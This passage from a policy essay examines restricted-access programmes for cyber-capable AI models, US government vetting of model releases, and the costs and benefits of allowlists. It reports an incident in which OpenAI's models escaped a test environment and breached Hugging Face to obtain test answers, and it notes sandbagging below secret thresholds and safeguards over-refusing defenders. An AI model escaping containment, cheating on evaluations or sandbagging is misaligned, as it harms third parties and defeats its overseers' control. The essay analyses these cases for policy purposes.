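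A testing firm can take a shorter route by citing a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The engineers could use Defense Access to find and report a flaw, earn a credit in their firm's name, and then apply for more access. This gives newcomers a way to build a record, which they lack when they are excluded from every list. However, a skilled gang could earn a credit the same way, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval to anyone who has one.

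Anthropic's biology safeguards stay the same in every tier of the cyber programme, so a tester cleared to attack a bank's computers gets the same answers about dangerous viruses as any other customer. This seems sensible, since skill at testing networks isn't evidence of laboratory experience. But it also means the programme doesn't help biologists whose legitimate work is blocked by the safeguards.

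### Hospitals, foreign organisations and small vendors

Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group had included few organisations from power, water and healthcare, and added others two months after the launch. The delay probably hurt hospitals less than it might seem, because they mostly run other companies' software. Hospitals still need people to install software fixes and look after old equipment. Funding for AI use doesn't provide those people, which may be why Anthropic's October programme for critical infrastructure also sends engineers to work on site.

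OpenAI has offered more money, committing $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and technical support in the United States and abroad, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. *Daybreak* lists local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers among those who can register for help over six months. The offer shows that OpenAI recognised the gap, but not how many small hospitals or water companies have used the help.

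Organisations outside the United States have had uneven access. Anthropic's June expansion covered more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had joined. But Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to some vetted American organisations, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Foreign organisations could apply for access through the merged programme from October. A European firm seeking the top tier still has to go through a review involving the US government.

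Smaller security vendors also gained access, but not always to the same models as larger ones. ArmorCode joined the Cyber Verification Program in August, and *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that this gave it access to Anthropic's most advanced models. A week later, Anthropic said the programme covered only its Opus and Sonnet models and that Mythos would follow. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had been in the group using Mythos since April. Rejections are harder to track because vendors have little reason to announce them.

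Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many approved defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI had heard the same complaint from researchers using GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of its advanced test requests.

### The "kingmaker" charge

Axios argued in June that Anthropic and OpenAI had become a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. Selective access also benefits the two AI companies commercially, because they can charge approved users while keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals. Both companies were considering going public at the time.

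Some vendors clearly think admission helps them sell. Elisity, which makes software for dividing networks into isolated parts, advertises itself as the first company in its market to announce a place in Anthropic's programme. It is less certain whether access improves vendors' products. The technology chief of SpecterOps, an early participant in OpenAI's programme, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks. But the testimonial concerns research rather than a product, and OpenAI published it to promote the model.

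AI developers that run trusted access programs have a conflict of interest when they also sell security products. Anthropic sells Claude Security and OpenAI sells Codex Security, and both compete with independent vendors' products. In August, Claude Security got access to Mythos 5 before the products of Anthropic's partners did. That day, Anthropic described the same upgrade for its partners' products as "coming soon". The delay may have had good technical reasons, such as checking that each product kept the model within its task.

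Approved users also give up some privacy. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data, which it needs to detect misuse by dishonest users who passed vetting. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for unfiltered models. However, a vendor may be giving details of its methods and unrepaired flaws to a company that sells a competing scanner.

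Permission to sell products built on a model matters more than permission to use it. OpenAI's standard Trusted Access terms forbid putting the models into products for customers, but its business partners can do so. OpenAI lists Accenture, IBM, EY, KPMG and PwC among these partners. It also says that too many defenders lack access. Companies can apply to become partners, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit. If the engineers got Daybreak Blue but no partnership, they could use the model to secure their own systems but couldn't build their service on it. A shop that wanted the model's help would have to buy it from one of the partners or from OpenAI.

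OpenAI has responded to the charge by saying that it also wants wide access and that frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools. It said it could not yet release them generally because it did not have strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. Defense Access opened to individuals in October and Daybreak Blue expanded to more individual researchers in November, and both changes support Anthropic's account.

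These changes address the complaint about research better than the one about products. An individual can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier and expect a decision within days, but a company that wants to sell a service built on the strongest models still needs approval from a laboratory that may be its competitor. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might be the best host for large security projects like Glasswing in the medium term. If that body also handled admissions, the laboratories would no longer decide which of their customers and rivals get access.

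## Government selection of who gets frontier models

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided largely on their own who could use their restricted models. That month the US government began taking part in those decisions, and for part of June it kept everyone from using two of Anthropic's models. It used a voluntary scheme that President Trump set up by executive order, and mandatory export controls.

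### The terms of Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to build two things. The first was a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of an AI model's ability to carry out cyber operations. Officials also had to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has reached the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so developers aren't guaranteed to learn how their own models did.

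The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no way for a company to apply.

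The order's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which could be weeks before it goes on general sale. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as coming before release. An earlier plan contemplated a 90-day review, according to Mondaq.

Under section 3(c), none of this can be read as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes this clause as ruling out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It also points out that the benchmark is what such an agency would need. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, not the powers they hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of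 those powers.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

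The directive gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak" (a way around Fable's safeguards) that amounted to asking the model to read a particular code base and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a lot to lose, and outsiders had no government account to compare with Anthropic's.

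Anthropic turned both models off for every customer worldwide within hours of the directive, which had not ordered a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). Five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) later wrote to the administration that Anthropic did this because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

Two weeks later, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), published on 25 June. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government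 had approved each company's participation, which OpenAI hadn't expected. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, saying it had told the government which companies were taking part. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

Also on 26 June, the Commerce Department cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. On 8 July, twelve days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

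### A nationality rule without a nationality check

The directive was written as a blocklist that refused foreign nationals but not Americans. Anthropic could enforce it only by identifying foreign nationals, and a company that sells software online typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and network address, none of which shows citizenship. A network address in Ohio, for example, suggests that the user is in Ohio, but the directive also covered foreign nationals there. To comply, Anthropic would have needed an allowlist that admitted only people who had proved they were American. It had no procedure for checking this, so the directive in effect barred everyone.

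If one of the two engineers were Canadian, the directive would have required cutting off her access to Fable 5 but not her American colleague's. In practice, the shutdown cut off both. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If 50 million of them were American (an invented number), the shutdown produced 50 million false exclusions that the government hadn't asked for.

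A working nationality check would also have had drawbacks. A non-citizen can hold a US driving licence, so a photo ID of the kind OpenAI accepts from security researchers may prove who someone is without proving their nationality. Requiring passports would have turned away users who don't have one or don't want to share it. Even a perfect check would have given access to American criminal groups. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

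The order in which access returned also matters for newcomers. Approved organisations got Mythos 5 back four days before the controls ended. Officials can review a few dozen names individually, but not millions of users, so a government that imposes a list in a hurry will tend to start with organisations that the developer and officials already know. GPT-5.6 needed no shutdown for much the same reason, because OpenAI could settle on its 20 or so partners before giving anyone access. A head start of four or twelve days is small, but it may be worth more to a security firm than to most businesses, since its rivals are looking for the same flaws.

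### Who chose the partners

In July, CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would create a central government body with authority to decide which partners get new models. The report relied on one person familiar with the matter, according to Quartz. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, officials would now have to approve partner lists like those for Project Glasswing and Daybreak. An official told CNBC in response that companies take part voluntarily and that the White House does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

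Gold Eagle appears to be the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump's order called for. The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate how companies and agencies find and repair software flaws, but doesn't task it with choosing a developer's customers.

A lawsuit over the framework produced better evidence, because the government had to list the documents it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises that list. The list includes 28 records, nearly all emails, in which officials told AI laboratories which trusted partners were cleared for pre-release access to a covered model. The earliest is from 25 June, the day before the limited release of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before the framework was ready. The latest is from 17 September.

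The official's denial could still be literally true, because clearing a company to use a model early is different from approving the model's release. But the denial would have misled anyone who took it to mean that officials had no say in who got the models.

One reason the government gave for withholding the emails hints at how companies get chosen. It said the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. If that is the usual route, officials pick from companies that a leading laboratory already serves and has put forward. The two engineers could be honest, skilled and useful to hundreds of shops without officials ever seeing their names. The same would be true of a rural hospital that buys no AI directly, although another part of the order tells officials to help such hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity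 tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### The August framework

Officials finished the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, on time. On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The next day, White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

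Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people briefed on that meeting. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two. Trump's order had tied the label to cyber capability alone, so the reported wording is vaguer and possibly broader. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, everyone who uses it is logged, and the developer's employees get only limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

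Models with downloadable weights are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. One practical reason is that nobody can limit a model to trusted partners once strangers have copies of it. The commercial effect is harder to judge. Nolan reports a view that the exemption helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles than the leaders. But she also reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model at all. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. It probably helps the two engineers, because an open-weight model is the only capable tool they can use without anybody's permission.

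Companies struggled to find out how to become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, publish ways to apply to their own programmes. Allied governments faced similar uncertainty about the White House list. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner, and the European Union declined to comment.

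### Two letters against secrecy

The five senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote on 3 August, before the White House meeting. They worried mainly about unpredictability. If officials can cut off an American model at any time under rules nobody has seen, they argued, developers may delay products, and customers at home and abroad may switch to Chinese models. They asked nine questions, including what criteria officials use, whether independent experts can help with the benchmark, and how a company can contest a decision.

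The senators' evidence for the switch to Chinese models is thin. They wrote that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown, but a share price doesn't measure use of the laboratory's models, and the rise may have had other causes. They also described a company that OpenAI's models had broken into, which investigated with a Chinese model because American ones kept refusing to help. Those refusals came from the developers' safeguards. The senators suspect that developers are overcorrecting out of fear of the government, which is possible, but the example doesn't establish it.

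Some of the reasoning in the U.S. Senate letter suggests that secret criteria favour incumbents, though the letter does not argue this directly. When the government stopped two of Anthropic's models, the company could keep selling its others while it negotiated. A start-up with one product would have had no revenue for eighteen days, and might have had no contacts in Washington.

A coalition of 28 organisations openly made the incumbency argument in a letter on 9 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. Gold (2026) first reported it in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The signatories warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at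 a disadvantage. It could also lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee.

The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) explains how this could happen. A review before release is a burden, and a company that knows what reviewers want can prepare for it while others guess. For example, a laboratory that was at the August meeting could immediately start building the secure environment with detailed access logs that is reportedly required. One that wasn't there might not learn of the requirement until it first submitted a model, a month before its planned launch.

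For now this probably harms few developers. Small laboratories rarely make models near the threshold, and those that release their weights are exempt. The leading developers are the ones reviewed, and their staff lose some access during the review. The argument is stronger for a newcomer about to reach the frontier with a closed model. It may be strongest for companies that want to use these models, a group the coalition barely discusses. Twenty such companies got GPT-5.6 early in June, and their competitors could not learn why they hadn't, because no selection rule had been published.

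### Reasons for secrecy and the fight over the records

According to The Next Web, the best security argument for secrecy is that published criteria would show sophisticated adversaries what reviewers do and don't check. A developer that knew the exact tests could also train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. A gang might use a list of partners to choose whose employees to target, since breaking into one partner could be easier than getting past a developer's vetting.

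These reasons are much stronger for hiding the tests than for hiding everything else. An attacker gains very little from knowing how long a review takes, who runs it, or what kinds of organisation can apply. The coalition accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security. Anthropic published the names of its Glasswing launch partners, although Microsoft was already an obvious target. A small water company with the same access might have a better reason to stay off a public list.

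The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus found nearly everything of interest blacked out (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

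Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the legal authority for all of it. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also relied on a 2015 cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality and the protection of internal advice. The only record it offered on legal authority was a draft executive order from May.

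The government has given its security reasons, but in terms too general for outsiders to evaluate. By early November 2026, it had not published the framework or any criteria for choosing partners, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

### When a voluntary list works as a licence

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Trump's order doesn't forbid developers from releasing a covered model without a review, so the framework is not a licence in the ordinary legal sense, but critics argue that it has the same effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Center for American Progress, which also signed the coalition's letter, regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer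 and believes that OpenAI complied two weeks later because of it.

The June events only partly fit Center for American Progress's description of an administration that punishes companies for not complying with its requests. Anthropic says it had spent the weeks before Fable's launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government, though it was also in a separate legal fight with the Defense Department, which may have played a role. The events showed other developers that even a company that had cooperated could lose its product overnight, which gives them a strong reason to want explicit approval before launching. OpenAI had other motives too. It said a short delay was the best path to a broad release, and it was working with officials on the framework. Just Security notes that companies often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest, and expects this one to give more power to both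 the industry and the White House.

The threat of a shutdown puts more pressure on a developer to seek clearance when waiting costs it less. Suppose a developer earns the same amount from a new model every day. It can wait twelve days for clearance, as OpenAI did, or launch at once and risk an eighteen-day shutdown like Anthropic's. Counting only lost sales, waiting makes sense if the chance of a shutdown is above 12/18, or two in three. If the review mostly overlaps with the developer's own testing and adds only three days, waiting makes sense above a one in six chance. A developer that also fears a longer ban, or losing customers who need a reliable supplier, would wait at much lower odds. A quick review would therefore be closer to compulsory in practice than a slow one.

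Participation is voluntary for the developer, but a company left off the list cannot get the model at any price until general release. That took a couple of weeks for GPT-5.6. For a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had no plans to release generally, the exclusion could last for the model's lifetime. During that time the list works as a licence to use the model, but without protections that licences normally include, such as published conditions and reasons for a refusal. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a refused company could not rely on the order in court.

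The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case. But while the list stays secret, a company or party that officials left out for a bad reason would have no way to tell.

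## The security case for vetting actors, premise by premise

AI developers and governments both defend their lists mainly on security grounds. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Much of the harm would come from actors that the list refuses.
2. List operators can check identity reliably.
3. An actor's identity and record predict its conduct.
4. Refused actors cannot soon get an equal capability elsewhere.
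5. Admitted actors use their lead to reduce harm.

Each premise can be partly true, but the list's benefit depends on all of them multiplied together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that strangers would cause 80% of the harm, that vetting stops 90% of the dangerous ones, and that 40% of those it stops find no substitute. The list then prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 29%, of the harm. Vetting that stopped every dangerous stranger would raise this only to 32%.

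Most of the evidence concerns hacking, because that is where developers run their largest lists.

### What the newest models can do

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' ability to attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

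*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that ordinary customers face, so the result indicates what a criminal might do with an unrestricted version, which developers reserve for vetted users. With that version, the gang from the earlier example could attempt a break-in for a few hundred dollars without recruiting a skilled hacker.

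### Harm from a known developer

In July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police but didn't know whose agent it was.

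Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype could exploit software flaws, with its usual filters off to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet connection, only a tool for installing software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that tool and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its database to get them. The attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

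OpenAI would be on almost any allowlist. Vetting its customers more strictly would have made no difference, because no customer was involved and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. Preventing a repeat depends on how developers contain models during their own tests, which none of the customer lists covers.

We can't tell from one accident what share of all harm comes from known actors. OpenAI called the breach unprecedented, and a week after disclosing it, the company had found no other activity by its models on that scale. Harm from strangers is also hard to count, because nobody can observe what a refused applicant would have done. The breach arguably also strengthens the case for keeping strangers out. If models did this while trying to cheat on a test, a gang that chose its own targets could do worse with the same models. It is reasonable to think that refused actors would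 cause much of the harm, but not to assume that admitted actors are safe.

### Borrowed identities and stolen accounts

Passport and company checks make it hard to open accounts in bulk. Like the checks banks run on their customers, they are weaker against someone who borrows a real person's identity or sets up a genuine company as a front.

Anyone using a stolen account avoids the check. OpenAI's models used stolen credentials in the Hugging Face breach, and they used publicly exposed login details to enter accounts on four other services. A system usually can't detect that the wrong party is using a valid credential, so an operator has to keep verifying users after admitting them.

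Keeping every vetted account secure gets harder as a list grows. Suppose a programme has 10,000 users, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having their account stolen in a given year. The operator should expect ten stolen accounts a year. If physical security keys prevent nine in ten thefts, the operator should still expect one a year, and a list ten times as long would bring the number back to ten.

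OpenAI wrote in May that wider access requires more confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check addresses only the first. It makes impersonation more expensive, which helps against opportunists but does not reliably stop a well-funded group.

### Good records and bad conduct

Even if the operator knows exactly who an applicant is, it still has to predict what the applicant will do. A criminal record or a history of abusing accounts is some evidence, but a clean record does little to rule out a first offense, and the two engineers have no record to examine.

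An organisation's AI agents can behave differently from the organisation itself. The Record quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and reports that the breach is likely to raise questions about liability and the adequacy of containment. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August noted that nobody had instructed the models to attack a third party. An operator that checked only OpenAI's identity, intentions and past would have missed the danger.

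It might have learned more from asking how OpenAI isolated its models, who watched them and how quickly someone could stop them. Most of OpenAI's repairs after the breach were in these areas. A two-person start-up without a long record could answer the same questions, though it might not be able to afford the best safeguards.

Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack. To work out what the intruder had done, its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, many of which contained real attack commands. They tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its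 own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

This was a false exclusion that hurt a defender during an attack, but it also partly supports vetting. The safeguards screened each request with too little information about who was making it. OpenAI's vetted users face fewer refusals when they analyse malware, so a defender who had joined beforehand could probably have done more of the work. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the breach.

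Vetting helps defenders if they complete it before an attack, because a company under attack can't wait two days for a decision. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

### How long refused actors have to wait

Refusing the gang access achieves little if it can download an equally good model. How soon it can do so depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the closed ones that developers keep on their own servers.

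Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability, using an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model arrives, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

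The lag in hacking ability appears somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from just under seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. For open-weight models released from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

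These figures suggest how long Project Glasswing's restrictions could have kept refused actors from getting an equivalent model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic in September, reports that similarly capable models "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has a commercial interest in casting doubt on Z.ai's models, but the five-month interval fits the other measurements. If the lag AISI measured holds, an open-weight model could match the hacking ability of September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

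Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the delay by limiting what those models learn. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%. Its predecessor had solved 33.3%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. A rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. A gang can choose whichever model is best for its purpose, so restraint by one laboratory doesn't help much unless the others follow.

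Z.ai instead used an allowlist for a short time before releasing its model publicly. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it spent two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners and then released the weights to everyone. AISI explains that once weights are public, a developer can't monitor or ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can often train away its refusals.

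Price is also a small obstacle. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. It put the cost at about $85 for the Claude models it used for comparison.

Refusal therefore delays most determined attackers by a few months rather than denying them the capability. The delay most helps targets that only the newest models can breach. A small company with weak security may already be vulnerable to a model that anyone can download.

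### What defenders do with the lead

Two ideas explain why a few months might still be valuable. "Differential access" means shaping who gets AI capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. An "adaptation buffer" is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, during which society can prepare. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) discusses both. Ee and Kraprayoon introduced the term "differential access" in a May 2025 report that proposed small coalitions of developers and key defenders, much like Glasswing.

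They warn that a buffer delays a model's benefits for everyone else and widens the divide between those who have access and those who don't. It also makes developers' claims harder to verify, because fewer outsiders can test the model. A buffer is justified only if defenders use the time it gives them.

Finding flaws has gone well. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 in critical software, and Anthropic's later count was much higher. Repairing them is harder to speed up. Ee and Kraprayoon think AI is so far much better at finding flaws than at developing repairs, so reports may arrive faster than people can sort them and then test and distribute the fixes. If the maintainers of some widely used programs received 5,000 reports and repaired 200 flaws in the first month (invented numbers), the other 4,800 would take two more years at that rate, far longer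 than the few months of extra time that a list provides.

Maintainers can't simply rush repairs, because a bad repair can break the systems it was meant to protect. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Administrators who install a repair also have to test it while keeping their services running.

Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while because it reveals where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with Firefox, whose maker publishes fixes before they reach users. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. A "fixed" flaw may therefore endanger users until they receive the update, and an attacker doesn't need to be on an allowlist to exploit it.

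Ee and Kraprayoon think a lead is useful only if someone decides which defenders need help first, turns models into tools those defenders can run, and gets the tools to them. One could choose defenders by reach, starting with cloud and security companies that serve many customers, or by consequences, starting with water, energy and transport. Glasswing's launch partners mostly fit the first approach. Ee and Kraprayoon observe that hospitals and ports often lack the staff to supervise a new tool, and that security vendors have little incentive to build products for such a small and varied market. They want governments to pay for some of this work, including engineers to install the tools on site.

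They compare a buffer without preparation to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept infections low for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because the vaccines were weaker and too few elderly people had taken them. The comparison is imperfect, since a repaired flaw stays repaired even if thousands remain, but it shows why the length of the delay is a poor measure of success. Five months in which maintainers fixed the worst flaws would be worth more than a year spent mostly collecting reports.

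### How many honest users a check refuses

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted model and 50 of them are malicious. The developer's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others. It therefore refuses 45 malicious applicants and about 5,000 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but wrongful refusals commonly outnumber correct ones when malicious applicants are rare.

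The check stops 45 malicious applicants but also refuses 5% of the 99,950 legitimate ones. That is about 5,000 people, or 111 for each malicious applicant it stops. The check is still effective at lowering the malicious share, which falls from one in 2,000 applicants to about one in 19,000 of those admitted.

If 60% of the 45 find a substitute, such as an open-weight model, the list keeps the capability from only 18 people, and the number of legitimate users refused for each of them rises to about 278. The table changes one number at a time from this starting point.

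| Number changed | Starting value | Lower value | Refusals per attacker | Higher value | Refusals per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants | 50 | 5 | 2,778 | 500 | 28 |
| Malicious applicants stopped | 90% | 50% | 500 | 100% | 250 |
| Legitimate applicants refused | 5% | 1% | 56 | 10% | 555 |
| Stopped applicants who find a substitute | 60% | 0% | 111 | 90% | 1,111 |

The number of malicious applicants matters most over these ranges, and developers don't know that number. A better detection rate barely helps because the check already catches nine in ten. Reducing wrongful refusals from 5% to 1% helps far more, and the operator has more control over this than over the supply of substitutes. The 60% might be close to zero in the week a model appears and close to 100% a year later, so the same list gets harder to justify as the model ages.

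Whether 278 wrongful refusals per attacker stopped is too many depends on how much damage each attacker would have done. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs society $2,000 in lost work. About 5,000 refusals then cost $10 million, so the list pays for itself if each of the 18 attackers would have done more than about $555,000 of damage. If vetting each applicant costs another $50, that threshold rises to about $833,000. If the typical attacker would have stolen $50,000, the list costs far more than it saves.

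A small chance of a catastrophe changes the result. If there is even a 1% chance that one of the 18 would have caused $1 billion of damage, perhaps by shutting down a power grid, averting that expected loss of $10 million roughly offsets the $10 million cost of wrongful refusals. This is the best argument for strict lists on the most capable models, but it requires evidence that the 18 could do such damage. The most skilled attackers are also the most likely to pass the check or find a substitute, so the list may mostly stop amateurs, although amateurs are more dangerous when a model does the skilled work for them.

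The refused users might also have prevented attacks. If one in 278 of them would have stopped an attack as damaging as those the list prevents, the security gain disappears. That rate seems high for ordinary applicants but not for people who look for security flaws for a living, like the two engineers. The example therefore supports a check that very rarely refuses legitimate security researchers, even if it occasionally admits a malicious one.

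### Accountability, deterrence and withdrawal

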